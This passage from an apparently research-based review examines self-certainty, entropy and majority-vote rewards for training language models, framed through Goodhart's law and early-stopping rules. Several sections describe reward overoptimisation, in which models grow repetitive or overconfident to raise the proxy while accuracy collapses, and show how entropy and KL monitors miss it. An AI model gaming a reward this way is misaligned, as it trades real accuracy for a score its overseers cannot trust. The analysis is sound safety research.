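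Zhang and colleagues used self-certainty to train the base model Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version. The table shows their accuracy during training.

| Steps | Base, MATH500 | Instruct, MATH500 | Base, GSM8K | Instruct, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.524 | 0.636 | 0.649 | 0.860 |
| 20 | 0.583 | 0.621 | 0.778 | 0.821 |
| 40 | 0.526 | 0.591 | 0.756 | 0.802 |
| 60 | 0.496 | 0.534 | 0.701 | 0.750 |
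| 80 | 0.454 | 0.496 | 0.670 | 0.745 |

The base model improved for 20 steps, but even its best scores were below those of the instruct model before training. After that, the two models declined at similar rates on MATH500, losing 0.129 and 0.125 by step 80. The main difference is that only the base model improved early on.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to policy entropy before training, which was 0.812 for the base model and 0.377 for the instruct model. These values are equivalent to choosing evenly among about 2.3 and 1.5 tokens, respectively.

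To test the explanation, they created intermediate models by averaging the weights of a base model and an instruct model:

merged weight = r × instruct weight + (1 − r) × base weight

For example, if a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the instruct model, a blend with r = 0.1 has a weight of 0.21. Each blend was then trained with the self-certainty reward.

| Instruct share r | Starting entropy | Result of training |
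|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.812 | Improved |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Improved |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Improved |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Improved |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
| 1 (instruct) | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

Low entropy could explain why the instruct model gained little, but not why it got worse. It may have got worse because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Two responses with rewards of 14.9 and 15.1 get the same advantages as two with rewards of 10 and 20. So training can keep making full-sized updates even when all the responses are almost equally confident and the remaining differences have nothing to do with correctness.

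### Is entropy the cause?

The experiment does not separate entropy from the other effects of instruction tuning. Every blend with an entropy of at least 0.489 improved, but so did every blend with an instruct share of at most 0.15. Anything else that changes with the instruct share, such as starting accuracy, response length or the ability to follow a format, would fit the results just as well.

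The blend at r = 0.20 suggests that entropy predicts training behaviour better than the instruct share does. Four fifths of each weight still came from the base model, but about 86% of the fall in entropy had already happened, and the blend behaved like the instruct model in training. However, the ability to follow instructions may appear just as early in the blending, so it could also explain this result.

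Formatting is the most obvious alternative explanation, since the base model's early gain on MATH500 came from more readable answers. An instruct model that already boxes its answers has little to gain this way. Zhang and colleagues themselves associate high entropy with poor instruction-following, so their account does not distinguish the two explanations. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) repeats the point about starting entropy but appears to rely on their paper.

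A cleaner test would lower the base model's entropy without changing its preferred tokens. Dividing the model's output scores by 0.5, for instance, squares the token probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. In the Australian example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59, but Canberra is still the most likely token. If low entropy prevents improvement, the adjusted model should stop benefiting from a confidence reward. If the reward works by correcting formatting, the model should still benefit as long as its answers remain badly formatted.

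### Newer tests on tuned models

He et al. compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a related model trained on step-by-step reasoning. The Qwen base model started with higher entropy, but its reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200 of majority-vote training, while the distilled model's reward accuracy stayed above 0.8. In a similar comparison, the base model Llama 3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned on example responses improved before collapsing.

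He and colleagues conclude that entropy does not determine whether training works. Their results are evidence against a simple rule that higher entropy is better, but they mostly concern how long training stays stable, while the blending experiment concerns whether accuracy rises at all. A base model could gain more accuracy at first and still collapse sooner. The two teams also used different rewards.

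In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether tuned models can improve. They trained three models on mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. Their method, SIF, also uses self-certainty, but it rewards a response only if it beats most of the other responses across several levels of token confidence. The table gives each method's result, in per cent, at the checkpoint with the best validation score.

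| Training reward | Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.68 | 24.02 | 39.18 |
| Average self-certainty | 24.91 | 34.48 | 43.46 |
| Majority vote | 27.07 | 35.56 | 43.72 |
| SIF | 26.89 | 39.09 | 46.61 |
| Correct answers | 27.55 | 36.09 | 43.81 |

Average self-certainty barely helped the instruction-tuned Llama model, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. But majority voting achieved more than 80% of the gain from correct answers, and SIF more than three quarters. Instruction tuning had therefore left room for the model to improve with a reward based on its own outputs.

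Qwen3-1.7B is also a tuned model, since the untuned version has "Base" in its name. Zhang and colleagues list it and Qwen3-4B among their base models, but the names and the long, self-checking responses in their paper suggest that they used the tuned versions. With a token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 0.591 to 0.788 in 80 steps. If Qwen3-4B was tuned, this result contradicts their claim that tuned models do not benefit.

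The length limit may explain much of that gain. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct answer, 9/256, then kept checking it until it reached the limit of 3,072 tokens without boxing an answer. On AIME questions, where the limit was 20,480 tokens, the same training lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 0.500 to 0.308. These scores are consistent with a set of only 26 questions, which would mean a drop from 13 correct answers to eight.

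The same caution applies to the results of Lu and colleagues, who also limited responses to 3,072 tokens. In a separate test, they used SIF to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on benchmark questions without the answers. Its MATH500 accuracy rose from 67.3% to 76.6%, but some of this gain could come from more responses finishing within the limit. But low entropy does not guarantee short responses. *ETR* (2026), a paper on efficient reasoning, reports that an entropy-minimisation reward produced maximum-length responses with near-zero accuracy.

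### A better measure of what is left to gain

Average entropy is a crude measure of how much a model can gain. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that average entropy did not rise or fall consistently with reasoning performance in tests on Qwen2.5-3B. The average combines entropy from successful and failed responses, and from reasoning and formatting.

Where in a response the model is uncertain also matters. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) took incorrect responses and regenerated them from different points. Restarting from a high-entropy passage gave higher accuracy than restarting from a low-entropy one, which tended to produce another wrong answer. If a model is already confident, most of its remaining errors may arise in low-entropy passages, and making it more confident would not correct them.

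The sharpening theorem suggests a more direct measure of the possible gain: the accuracy of the untrained model's majority vote minus the average accuracy of a single sampled response. In the earlier example with six right majorities out of ten, this difference was 0.60 − 0.34 = 0.26. If the majority answers had a 95% share, a single response would be right about 58% of the time, leaving only 0.02 to gain. With two right majorities out of ten, the difference was 0.20 − 0.28 = −0.08, so sharpening would lower accuracy even though the model was far from certain. Researchers could estimate this difference before training from a small set of questions with known answers.

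## Which kinds of Goodhart failure are these, and what limits them?

Further optimisation can start to lower a model's accuracy, and we cannot tell when this will happen from how much the model could gain. Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms that can cause this decline, and they need different remedies. Most of the failures described so far come from either raising confidence without improving the knowledge behind it or pushing a model far outside its normal behaviour. Small datasets and more selective rewards can reduce the harm, but monitoring confidence alone cannot reliably detect it.

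### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimisation causes in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It describes four types.

In the *regressional* type, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so a high score partly reflects luck. If the goal and the noise are independent and follow the same distribution, centred on zero, an option that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected goal value of 2. Choosing high scorers still helps, but their goal values are lower on average than their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.

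In the *extremal* type, optimisation pushes the measure to extreme values, where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limit.

In the *causal* type, the proxy and the goal normally rise together, but acting on the proxy does not improve the goal. For example, a teacher who raises students' grades by changing them does not teach the students anything.

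In the *adversarial* type, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes these boundaries, objecting that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional type does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is reasonable here, because noise makes confidence less useful for selecting answers but does not by itself make it harmful.

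### Sorting the failures

| Failure | Closest type | Where the label fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| The most confident of several responses is wrong | Regressional | Selecting by confidence can still help on average |
| Training strengthens a wrong answer | Causal | The same training strengthens right answers to other questions |
| Label mass or formatting improves, but not discrimination | Causal | Accuracy can rise if the model had been giving invalid answers |
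| Confidence in copied text rises, but not copying accuracy | Causal | Accuracy stays the same instead of falling |
| Responses become very short or repetitive | Extremal | This also raises the measure directly, as in the causal type |
| The model gives nearly every question the same answer | Extremal | The reward changes along with the model |
| A probe detects "Banana" instead of the truth | None | Both features can minimise the loss, however strong the optimisation |
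| Accuracy starts at 100% and does not rise | None | The test cannot record an improvement |
| The optimiser memorises the demonstrated labels | Overfitting | Some researchers count overfitting as a Goodhart failure |

Making a model more confident in a wrong answer is a causal Goodhart failure because confidence and accuracy both depend on what the model knows. A model that knows a fact tends to give the right answer with high probability, but training can also raise an answer's probability without adding knowledge, just as a teacher can raise grades without students learning more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better.

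The collapse to a single answer fits the extremal type if each version of the model counts as one option. Among versions close to the original, more agreement went with higher accuracy, but among versions further away it went with lower accuracy. The fit is worse if each response counts as an option, because Manheim and Garrabrant assume a fixed proxy, whereas the reward for a given response changes during training as the model's probabilities change.

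None of these failures has to be classed as adversarial. Reinforcement learning makes any rewarded behaviour more common, whether or not the model has goals of its own. That is enough to explain why a model repeats itself when repetition lowers its entropy, even though the behaviour may resemble that of the cobra breeders.

Qwen's result on Order Check reflects a limit of the test and is not a Goodhart failure at all.

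Memorising a few demonstrated labels is ordinary overfitting. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. That is defensible, but distinguishing overfitting from other Goodhart failures is useful in practice. Leaving one demonstration out of the proxy would expose memorised labels but not a rise in label mass, because the model would also put more probability on True and False for the held-out demonstration.

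### Why does optimisation help first and hurt later?

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall with geometry. They describe a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides, because no action can have a probability below zero. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

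If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the shape, for instance when an action's probability falls to zero. Optimisation then continues along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose the angle is about 53 degrees, so each unit of movement in the proxy's direction raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.6. After one unit, the policy reaches a side along which the proxy rises by only 0.6 per unit. The table shows the next two units of movement if that side leads away from the true reward's direction and if it leads towards it.

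| Position | Proxy | True reward, side leads away | True reward, side leads towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy reaches the side | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two units further | 2.2 | 0.04 | 2.60 |

Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping rule from this picture. If θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, optimisation should stop once the proxy rises by less than sin θ per unit of movement (with the proxy's direction scaled to length one). Here sin θ is 0.8, so the rule stops at the side, where the rate drops from 1 to 0.6. Stopping there avoids the fall to 0.04 in one case but gives up the rise to 2.60 in the other. The rule stops at the same point in both cases because the proxy behaves identically in them.

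In simulations with grids, trees and randomly generated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment.

The guarantee would cover confidence rewards only under assumptions that are hard to meet. It requires the proxy to be a fixed reward, but a confidence reward changes with the model. He et al. came close to a fixed reward by keeping the majority answers the same throughout training, and accuracy still fell to zero. However, they measured accuracy on new questions, while the geometric account concerns the situations the policy was trained in.

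The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle. Estimating this limit requires correct answers to at least a sample of questions, and if the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Finally, the rule requires measuring how far the policy has moved, which is difficult for a language model because every possible beginning of a response counts as a separate situation.

The embedding search does not train a policy, so the account applies to it only by analogy. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that raising their proxy moves the prompt in a direction that also improves answers. In the geometric picture, this means an angle below 90 degrees, which guarantees only an initial gain. Their search stops when the proxy no longer rises or after 250 steps. The first stopping rule corresponds to setting θ to zero, as if the proxy were perfect.

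### Does it matter how large the proxy's errors can get?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on a different account. Let G be the goal, M the proxy and ξ = M − G the proxy's error. The account treats stronger optimisation as raising the threshold that a model's M must exceed for the model to be eligible for selection.

The result depends largely on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often very large values occur. These values are extremely rare in a normal distribution and much more common in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law. A very high proxy score usually means a high goal value if the goal has the heavier tail, but a very large error if the error does. In the latter case, optimisation stops helping (weak Goodhart) or makes the goal worse (strong Goodhart).

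Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens when the goal and the error are related. Suppose both are normally distributed, with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b. Above a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, the average goal is two thirds of m, so it keeps rising with the threshold, but the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the selected models falls towards zero. The researchers call this benign Goodhart. A correlation test on heavily optimised models or prompts could therefore show almost no correlation even while optimisation was still raising the average goal.

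In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The average goal then falls in proportion to 1/mᵏ, where k is larger for errors with a lighter tail. This reverses the usual pattern, so predicting the outcome requires knowing how the errors relate to the goal as well as how heavy their tail is.

Most confidence proxies do not have the unlimited tails that these results assume. Accuracy, the embedding search's proxy and the majority-vote reward all lie between 0 and 1, so these proxies' errors are limited too. Self-certainty is an exception because it grows without limit as the probability of any token approaches zero.

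Even for self-certainty, heavy tails alone could not explain a fall to zero accuracy. If the error were independent of accuracy, the models above a high threshold would be at least as accurate on average as the whole group, because the threshold would still favour more accurate models. Their average accuracy can be lower only if less accurate models have larger errors, as happens when repetitive text makes a model confident.

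Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot write down everything they want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation. On mathematics questions, where the only goal is accuracy, researchers can find that point by testing the model on questions with known answers. The argument is stronger where no answers are available, which is also where a confidence reward would be most useful.

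Lu and colleagues constructed a small example in which rewarding self-certainty makes accuracy rise and then fall. Each response has two tokens and is correct only if the first is C. The model is least certain of the second token after B, more certain after C and most certain after W. Training therefore moves probability from B towards C and W, and later from C to W.

| Stage | B (wrong) | C (right) | W (wrong) |
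|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Highest accuracy | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Later | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Average self-certainty rises throughout the decline. The winning answer started with a probability of only 1%, so self-certainty does not always strengthen the majority answer in the way the sharpening theorem describes. The example proves that such a collapse is possible, but its numbers were chosen to produce one.

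### Can early stopping prevent the harm?

Saglam and Kalogerias propose stricter early stopping for cases like Duplication Check but do not test it. If the proxy follows the same curve in two runs, a stopping rule that uses only the proxy will stop both at the same step, even if accuracy is rising in one and falling in the other.

Lu and colleagues used Intuitor, which rewards average self-certainty, to train Qwen3-1.7B on 7,420 mathematics problems. Between steps 30 and 80, self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while accuracy on separate validation questions fell from 73.43% to zero. In a run with Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy also fell to zero, while self-certainty rose from 33.29 at step 20 to 35.98 at step 40. Llama's 35.98 is far below the 55.03 that Qwen had when its accuracy was near its best, so a safe level of self-certainty for one model may be meaningless for another.

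One problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 284, and then for the sum of the proper divisors of that total. After 20 steps of Intuitor training, Qwen answered correctly. After 115 steps, it worked out that 284 ÷ 2 = 142 but left 142 off its list of divisors, then repeatedly checked the incomplete list. Average self-certainty was 93.74 for the correct response and 101.60 for the wrong one.

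The researchers also tried excluding responses that crossed fixed limits on self-certainty or entropy. This gave little protection, even though they chose the limits after seeing where accuracy, measured against correct answers, declined in a preliminary run. Intuitor's decline was much milder in this comparison, from a peak of 69.7% to 62.7%. The limit on self-certainty raised the final accuracy to 64.3% but lowered the peak to 68.9%. The limit on entropy lowered the final accuracy to 61.4% and the peak to 66.7%.

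Using accuracy on labelled questions to decide when to stop training is more reliable. With 200 questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is precise enough to catch a collapse but not a decline of one or two points. This makes the training procedure depend on an answer key, although the reward still doesn't need one.

### Training on fewer problems

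He et al. used majority voting to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run took 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Performance remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In repeated runs with three random seeds, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

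A model can apparently become confident about a few problems individually without much change to its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the trained model's KL divergence from the original was only 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. This also fits Ding's simplified model, in which the influence of other questions matters more as the dataset grows.

The stability did not depend on good majority answers. When the researchers trained on 32 problems chosen because almost every majority answer was wrong, accuracy on 2024 AIME questions still improved. They also trained on the 40 questions of an AMC test without using the answers, and accuracy rose and then levelled off.

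The boundary between 128 and 512 comes from one small model, one reward and one collection of problems, so it is not a general safety limit. A small dataset also does not correct a wrong majority answer, as the earlier collapse on 2025 AIME questions shows.

The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. It serves as a predictor of how much a model would gain from training on correct answers. The table gives the results with the default training settings, along with the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 before training. Gains and gaps are in percentage points on AIME 2024 questions.

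| Model | Model Collapse Step | Gain from training on correct answers | Pass@256 minus pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.42 | 6.67 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 40 | 1.01 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 | 20.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 | 60.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 | 36.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 | 56.67 |

The collapse step has a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the gain, compared with 0.85 for the pass@k gap. This is only weak evidence that the collapse step is the better predictor, because the comparison covers seven models, five of them from the Qwen family. The collapse step also can't be used to decide how long confidence training can safely run, because test accuracy can start to fall well before reward accuracy nears zero.

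### Rewarding confidence more selectively

Lu and colleagues designed Selective Internal Feedback (SIF) after finding that rewarding only a response's most certain tokens raised accuracy quickly but led to a large decline, while rewarding only the least certain ones preserved more of the early gain. SIF therefore compares responses at several levels of certainty:

1. The model gives eight responses to a question. The software excludes any with fewer than 550 tokens and sorts the tokens of each remaining response from most to least certain.
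2. It takes ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly from the top of the sorted list to the bottom, and averages the self-certainty in each.
3. It compares every pair of responses window by window. A response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. If all the responses to a question earn the same reward, the software leaves that question out of the update.

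With eight eligible responses, a winner has to beat six of the other seven, so at most two can earn the reward. Suppose response A scores 10 points higher than B in one window and 1 point lower in the other nine. A has the higher average, so a reward based on the average would favour A. Under SIF, B beats A because it wins nine of the ten windows.

SIF remained much more stable than Intuitor. Its final checkpoints averaged 26.17% over 12 benchmarks for Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, 39.19% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 45.29% for Qwen3-1.7B. These averages were 1.3, 4.7 and 1.8 points above those of Intuitor's best checkpoints, which the researchers chose using labelled validation questions. For Llama, SIF's final checkpoint scored 1.4 points lower than the best checkpoint from training on correct answers, but it scored 3.1 points higher for Qwen2.5 and 1.5 points higher for Qwen3.

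Self-certainty is unlikely to carry more information about correctness than the correct answers do. The results for Qwen3-1.7B on individual benchmarks suggest another explanation.

| Benchmark | Before training | Intuitor, best | SIF, final | Correct answers, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 10.00% | 15.21% | 17.29% | 14.59% |
| Olympiad problems | 32.86% | 44.34% | 46.74% | 40.49% |
| JEEBench (science) | 26.89% | 36.04% | 37.28% | 31.95% |
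| GSM8K | 88.09% | 82.93% | 83.58% | 88.19% |

Both self-certainty methods outperformed training on correct answers on the harder benchmarks but lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the easiest of the four. A change in response length could explain this. Qwen3-1.7B often reaches the 3,072-token limit before answering, so a reward that led it to finish in time would raise accuracy most on hard problems. Scoring the same responses with a higher limit would test this.

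Removing SIF's window comparisons and length rule in a 40-step test lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks only from 47.24% to 46.75%, still well above Intuitor's 42.70%. With eight responses, this leaves a reward for the two with the highest average self-certainty. In a separate, longer run using the same reward, called Top-2, accuracy reached 75.89% after 20 steps and fell to 6.14% after 115. The window comparisons, the length rule or both therefore seem to matter for stability mainly in longer training.

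Randomly discarding some of Intuitor's training responses did not prevent the collapse. Accuracy still fell to zero when the researchers discarded 10% of responses, and to 15.14% when they discarded 40%. Each result comes from a single run. SIF's accuracy on its training questions also fell, from 75.20% midway through training to 71.09% at the end. Its runs lasted only 115 steps, whereas the most stable settings that He and colleagues tried took about 1,000 steps to collapse, so SIF may also delay the decline without preventing it.

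### Checks from outside the model

A reward can instead come from a check that does not depend on confidence. In the Countdown task, a model has to combine numbers to reach a target, such as 3, 5 and 9 to make 42. The model has to search for (5 + 9) × 3 but can check it with one calculation. He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 such problems and had each model judge its own solutions. Both models became more accurate than when they were rewarded for average log-probability. Reward accuracy fell around step 200 but recovered and stayed above 0.5.

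The source of the reward is not entirely clear. According to the paper, the reward calculation used a ground-truth function to check whether each expression reached the target. A reward taken directly from that function would always have been accurate, but the reported reward accuracy was not perfect. The experiment is therefore not clean evidence that a model can supervise itself. This hardly matters in practice for Countdown, since a program can check the arithmetic without an answer key, but many questions have no such test.

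Researchers also need to monitor training with measures that are independent of the reward. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Many responses probably reached the 256-token limit before giving an answer. The reward did not involve confidence, but the failure is relevant to any proxy.

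A score meant to detect responses that looked expert, whether or not they were correct, used the same three features as the reward and in practice depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could not separate right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between the reward and correctness stayed near zero, which did reveal the problem, but calculating it requires the correct answers.

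Monitoring policy entropy while rewarding self-certainty has a similar weakness. Both depend on how concentrated the model's probabilities are, so a fall in entropy mostly confirms that the reward is having its intended effect. KL divergence from the original model can mislead too. Early in the legal experiment, the number of correct answers fell from 42 to 28 out of 84 while the KL divergence was still only 0.007.

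Whether a model is optimised for confidence or correctness may matter less when the optimisation is weak. *Confidence and Correctness Are Indistinguishable to a Prompted Model on Multimodal Geometry* tested this with Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B, two models that can read diagrams. Over four rounds of geometry problems, one version reused the model's most confident solutions as examples in later prompts, and the other reused its correct ones. Neither version changed the model's weights, and the two produced statistically indistinguishable accuracy and calibration.

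This could mean that choosing a few examples by confidence adds some noise without pushing the model to extremes, or that the examples had little effect of any kind. Average confidence in wrong answers was 0.70 for Claude and 0.94 for Pixtral, and reusing correct solutions did not reduce it for either model.
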